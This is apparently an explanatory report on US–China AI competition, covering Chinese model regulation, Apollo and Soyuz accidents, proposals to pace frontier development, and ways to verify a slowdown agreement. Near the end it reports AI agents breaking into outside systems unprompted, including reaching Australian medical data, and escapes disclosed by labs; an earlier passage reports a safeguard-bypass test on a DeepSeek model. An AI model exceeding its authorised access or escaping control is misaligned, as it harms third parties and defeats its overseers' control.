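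Share prices provide no consistent evidence of how investors view caution. AI shares fell in September, when the heads of several companies called for slower development. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay. Investors may have liked the caution, but Nolan reports that rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the preceding weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with safety.

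Anthropic's reputation for care is disputed. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. If even close observers disagree about which company is most careful, customers will find it hard to reward that company.

### How China checks its models

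Chinese developers face a regulatory check that American developers don't. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can also test the model. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023, when Chinese companies were eager to compete with ChatGPT, but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after officials approved it.

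A 2024 technical standard calls for a test set of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permissible questions, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

These tests mainly protect the Communist Party and, to some extent, consumers. The 31 risks begin with content that threatens state power or national unity, then cover discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. A model could pass every test and still help someone attack a power station. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only for its own research, where an AI that does AI research would first cause trouble.

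Beijing has also relaxed its rules in the name of progress. The first draft of the 2023 regulation would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version calls only for steps to improve accuracy and says that the state encourages innovation. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, has argued that officials regulate AI companies leniently to help them compete, and that risks could build up as a result. Washington's approach has been fairly similar, although it removed rules altogether instead of relaxing them.

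Chinese companies have published less about their models' dangerous abilities than the leading American companies have. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek reported safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the model's weights. Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3 left out cyber and biological skills, and nobody outside the company knows whether it tested them privately.

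In 2025, CAISI tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but other laboratories can easily check the result because anyone can download the model.

Safety practices also seem to vary among developers in the same country. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight developers on safety. The Chinese companies Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. In both countries, companies trying to catch up did worse than the leaders. This could be because followers take more risks, but a simpler explanation is that smaller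 or newer safety teams publish less.

### Whether China tolerates more risk

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that China was more likely than the United States to cause an AI catastrophe. They thought its officials were lax about technological hazards and poor at handling crises, because subordinates hide bad news and the press can't expose it. The Chinese public is also unusually optimistic about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 percent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

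China's high-speed railways provide evidence for both sides of this argument. The government built the network extremely fast, and in July 2011 two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Official investigators found serious design flaws in the signalling equipment and failures in the checks before it went into use. Haste had contributed to the accident, but the government then cut the top speed on its fastest lines from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour and did not restore it for six years. After a severe AI accident, there might be no similar chance to correct mistakes and try again.

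Optimism about AI is weak evidence of recklessness, since people may trust a technology because they expect officials to control it. Secrecy about accidents is a better reason for concern, but it is not limited to China. According to Jackson, OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government that its agents had accessed medical data.

Some evidence suggests that competition has hurried Chinese developers. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release its next reasoning model, R2, in early May but wanted to release it sooner. R2 did not appear that spring, and the Financial Times later attributed the delay to failed attempts to train it on Huawei's chips. Alibaba released a model in response to DeepSeek on the first day of the 2025 Lunar New Year holiday, an odd time for a launch. This is the clearest Chinese example, and as in the United States, it involves a domestic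 rival. No one has shown that Alibaba dropped a safety test to meet the date.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The most recent clear case of state rivalry leading to a fatal shortcut dates from 1967. Six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy had set the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

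NASA's review board found vulnerable wiring, poor workmanship and inadequate preparations for an emergency. Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. Samuel Phillips, the general who ran the Apollo programme, had complained to the capsule's manufacturer in 1965 about its delays and the quality of its work. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his staff after the fire that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule.

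Histories of the Apollo programme usually treat the deadline as one of several causes of the Apollo 1 fire. Earlier American capsules had also used pure oxygen, and years without a fire had made engineers overconfident. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, told Congress that he and his colleagues had not fully understood the danger. A later deadline would have saved the crew only if someone had used the extra time to reconsider the use of pure oxygen.

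The link between rivalry and haste is stronger for Soyuz 1. The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, during which the United States had completed ten crewed Gemini flights. Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular mission in which two ships would meet in orbit and exchange crew members. All three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz craft had gone wrong. The first went out of control, the second ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and in the third a hole burned through the heat shield. Managers sent Vladimir Komarov up anyway on 23 April 1967. He died the next day when his parachute failed.

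Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, the standard English-language history of the Soviet programme, describes the political pressure on the programme but also its own weaknesses. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had died in 1966, rival design bureaus competed for resources, and the engineers persuaded themselves that they had fixed the faults. The parachute had worked in the third test, so they had no particular reason to distrust it, but they skipped the obvious check of requiring one successful flight without a crew. If they had used that capsule for such a flight, the same fault would have destroyed an empty spacecraft.

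Both countries then stopped flying crews for at least about a year and a half while they redesigned their spacecraft. The United States still reached the Moon in 1969, partly because the Soviet Union had to stop as well. NASA had no American competitor, so historians can trace its deadline to the Soviet Union with some confidence. OpenAI has at least four American competitors, so it would probably have had reasons to hurry GPT-4o and o3 even without DeepSeek.

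## Whether the United States and China can slow down together

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and Presidents Trump and Xi began to discuss the risks of AI. By early December the two countries had agreed to talk but not to limit anything. To agree on limits, each would have to be able to check that the other was complying, which could expose the secrets both want to keep.

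### The employees' request

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that the world might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

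The signatories asked only that Washington back work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for a slowdown, and signing committed them to nothing. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

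### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training. He proposes three steps, which could happen in a different order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts much the same access as its employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
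2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on holding back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

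Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei considers that step the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

China is the main reason for the third step and also limits how far the second can go. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Suppose the lead is eight months and American companies work at half speed. China catches up after 16 months, during which the Americans make eight months' progress. This gives them eight extra months for safety work, the same as if they had stopped completely until China caught up. They could gain more only if China slowed down too.

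Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, but none of them promised anything specific. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant.

### Trump's response and the talks with China

Trump called the warnings a hoax. On 19 September he wrote that his government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). He thought the existing courts could deal with anything bad.

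A week later, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November and more work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These commitments require the two governments to talk, but not to slow down or let anyone inspect their laboratories.

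Two American think tanks wanted the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposed that the two sides define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress recommended that the two countries write joint guidelines for managing very rapid progress and start preparing ways to check compliance.

On 29 September, Trump and six American companies signed the White House accord, with its four layers of internal and external control. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, Mascellino reports, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's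 adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

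If Bessent is right, the leaders have broadened a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on the 2024 agreement with official talks about military AI. Neither promise would slow the development of more capable models, and the two countries have no obvious way to check what each other's commanders do.

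### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that American law cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing. These rules would bind American developers whatever China did. Until Congress acts, the only commitments are Anthropic's own, chiefly its experimental 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next model.

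Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted the six weeks mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. So part of the delay will go into protecting secrets. Amodei also restated his third step, which is for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up the incident channel.

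### Objections from all sides

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but calls the standard of safety that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by doing so itself. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that a plan published in July calls for a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would then approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

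Those who want a ten-year slowdown have a consistent case. If making AI safe takes many years, no American lead is long enough, and an agreement with China has to come first rather than last. But a ten-year agreement would have to survive several changes of leadership and technology, and both sides would have ten years to cheat.

Others suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their appeals were just a bid for "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates. A large developer can afford auditors and waiting periods that might ruin a small one. Berkowitz also notes that the endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when lawmakers were demanding action, so supporting a slowdown may have been the companies' best chance of avoiding harsher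 rules. Since then OpenAI has withheld a model and Anthropic has delayed one, which partly answers Sacks. Officials in Beijing could still ask why the country that is ahead is proposing that everybody slow down.

Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that America must win the race, and that smuggling and gaps in the export rules may already have let vast quantities of advanced American AI technology reach China. If he is right, the American lead may be shorter than it looks. That is a strong argument against slowing down alone but a weaker one against slowing down together, since a country that fears its rival's progress should welcome a way to limit it.

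Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination, because military power also depends on factories, energy, allies and logistics. To the extent that this is true, each side would lose less if the other cheated, so an agreement should be easier to reach.

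### Checking a rival without seeing its secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner objected to a treaty because a state could gain too much by cheating. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that the right technical tools would let each country slow down without naively trusting the other, as they did in nuclear arms control. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An AI agreement would also need a way for inspectors to check compliance without seeing secrets.

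How well this could work depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | How the rival could check | What the check would expose | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory records and inspections | Total computing power | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Their location and size | Use many small sites |
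| Large training runs | Records kept by the chips | Little, if both sides trust the equipment | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| AI that does AI research | Evaluators inside the company | Most of its methods | Keep some projects from the evaluators |
| New algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | The ideas themselves | Say nothing |

Chips are the easiest to count, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99^300). This works only for declared chips, and if Feith is right about smuggling, nobody knows how many chips China should be declaring.

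A chip could also report its own location or use, but the other side may see that as spying. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking features or back doors. Nvidia denied that it did. Both countries would probably have to help design any such feature before either would accept it.

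Large data centres are hard to hide. Running and cooling 100,000 advanced chips takes roughly 140 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines while revealing almost nothing to a rival about the models inside.

It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which works roughly like this:

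1. Every so often, each chip records a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint.
2. Inspectors pick some chips at random and read the fingerprints.
3. The developer provides the records of the training run that produced those weights.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats a small part of the run and checks that the result matches the fingerprint.

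The inspectors need to learn only whether the run obeyed the rules, but the training records contain the developer's methods. Both sides must therefore be able to trust the computer that checks the records in the last step. A side that had tampered with it could steal the records or get a forbidden run approved. Reinforcement learning has also made training harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the run answering problems, which can look like ordinary work for customers.

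Algorithms are the hardest part of a joint slowdown. At the growth rates used earlier, each year compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. If both countries stopped adding compute, effective compute would still triple each year, so progress would continue at about 40 percent of its present pace (ln 3 ÷ ln 15). If AI then made algorithms improve two and a half times as fast, progress would return to its present pace.

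A limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But any progress that continued would make hidden projects easier. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 3,700 after three years. Those chips would use about 5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. The limits in an agreement based on the number of chips would therefore have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

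Amodei's speed limit on AI that improves AI targets this problem more directly, but only someone inside the company could check it. An embedded evaluator who examines how a company trains its models sees many of the insights that RAND's researchers want to protect with compartments and security clearances. Americans could do this job at American companies, but Beijing would have little reason to accept their word, and no American government is likely to let Chinese evaluators in.

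Inspectors can also be spies. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Even honest inspectors would reveal something useful, because a rival that knows how many chips a company has and how long it has used them can estimate the company's progress. Knowing this could make a close race more dangerous.

The two countries could begin by limiting chips and large data centres, which they can check without revealing their methods. This would slow the growth of compute but would not cover automated research, the subject of the employees' statement. The employees were right to ask for better verification tools first, because tools that cover automated research do not yet exist.

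### Making AI safer in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding agreements between the United States and China are probably impossible for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it believed its own security required this, whatever the other did. Each country would make the most important decisions domestically.

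Sheehan thinks contact between the governments is still worthwhile, for two reasons. The first is that safety methods can spread. American researchers have more experience testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape human control. China has more experience with laws that require models to be registered and tested, and Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from this without copying Chinese censorship. Teaching a rival to test for a dangerous ability can come close to teaching it to build that ability, so he suggests weighing how much each method improves safety against how much it adds to capability. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even adversaries to adopt it.

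The other reason is that each government would learn how seriously the other takes the risks. Without that information, each will assume that its rival is neglecting safety to go faster. Officials can't simply believe what their counterparts tell them, but Sheehan says it often becomes clear in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a problem. This information is also safer to exchange than details of a model's strength, because it can remove a reason to hurry without showing how close the race is.

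Self-interest can make a country only so cautious, because other countries bear part of the harm if an accident crosses borders. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, but the two governments can start it at once, with no inspectors and very little trust.

Transformer warns that talk of a race may be undermining this kind of cooperation when the world needs it most. The 2026 summits suggest that some cooperation is still possible, since Trump agreed to the incident channel within days of promising not to hinder the industry.

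### When an accident looks like an attack

The incident channel could matter sooner than any agreement to slow down. In 2026, American companies' models broke into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to. For example, OpenAI's agents reached Australian medical data. If similar agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would have seen an unusually capable hacker breaking in from American servers. They might have concluded that the United States was preparing an attack, and responded before anyone in Washington knew what had happened. China has particular reason to worry, because the escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed all involved American models.

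A quick message could prevent such a mistake, but only if it reached the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not heard about it. A warning about an AI incident would have to go from a private company to its government, then to the other government, and finally to whoever was defending the network, perhaps within minutes.

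The government receiving the message would also have to believe it, since a real attacker would also say it was an accident. The most convincing evidence would be the model's logs and instructions, but these could also reveal how the company's agents work. The two countries could agree in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as which addresses the agents used and when the company shut them down. Those facts would help the victim stop the intrusion without revealing how the model was built.

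### Whether chip controls help or harm an agreement

Export controls give the United States more room to slow down by itself. Anthropic credits them, together with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' large lead in compute. Mowshowitz says Amodei uses this to tell people who fear losing to China that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore supports three bills in Congress that would tighten the controls.

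The controls also make an agreement less attractive to China. If both countries stopped adding chips now, the United States would keep its advantage for as long as the agreement lasted, so Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer to wait until their factories had caught up. The controls push China to build a separate chip industry too, and outsiders would find its output much harder to count than chips from Taiwan.

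The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the theory of controlling AI development by restricting hardware, which researchers concerned with AI alignment helped to popularise. An agreement to slow down would restrict hardware in both countries. Washington has spent years imposing such restrictions only on China, so Beijing may be difficult to persuade that their purpose is now safety.

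Sheehan opposes offering to relax the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He argues that safety work takes sustained effort, and that officials who do it only as a concession will do it badly. If relaxed controls are all China wants from the talks, he thinks the United States should leave the talks.

This is convincing for research and testing, where nobody can measure the other side's effort, but less so for things that inspectors can count. China could agree to declare its chips and admit inspectors without sharing American fears about AI, just as the Soviet Union allowed inspections of its missile sites without trusting the United States. If Washington let China buy a limited number of extra chips for each year of successful inspections, it could stop the sales as soon as the inspections stopped. It could not take back chips it had already sold, so the first shipments would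 have to be small enough that China would gain little by taking them and then leaving the agreement.
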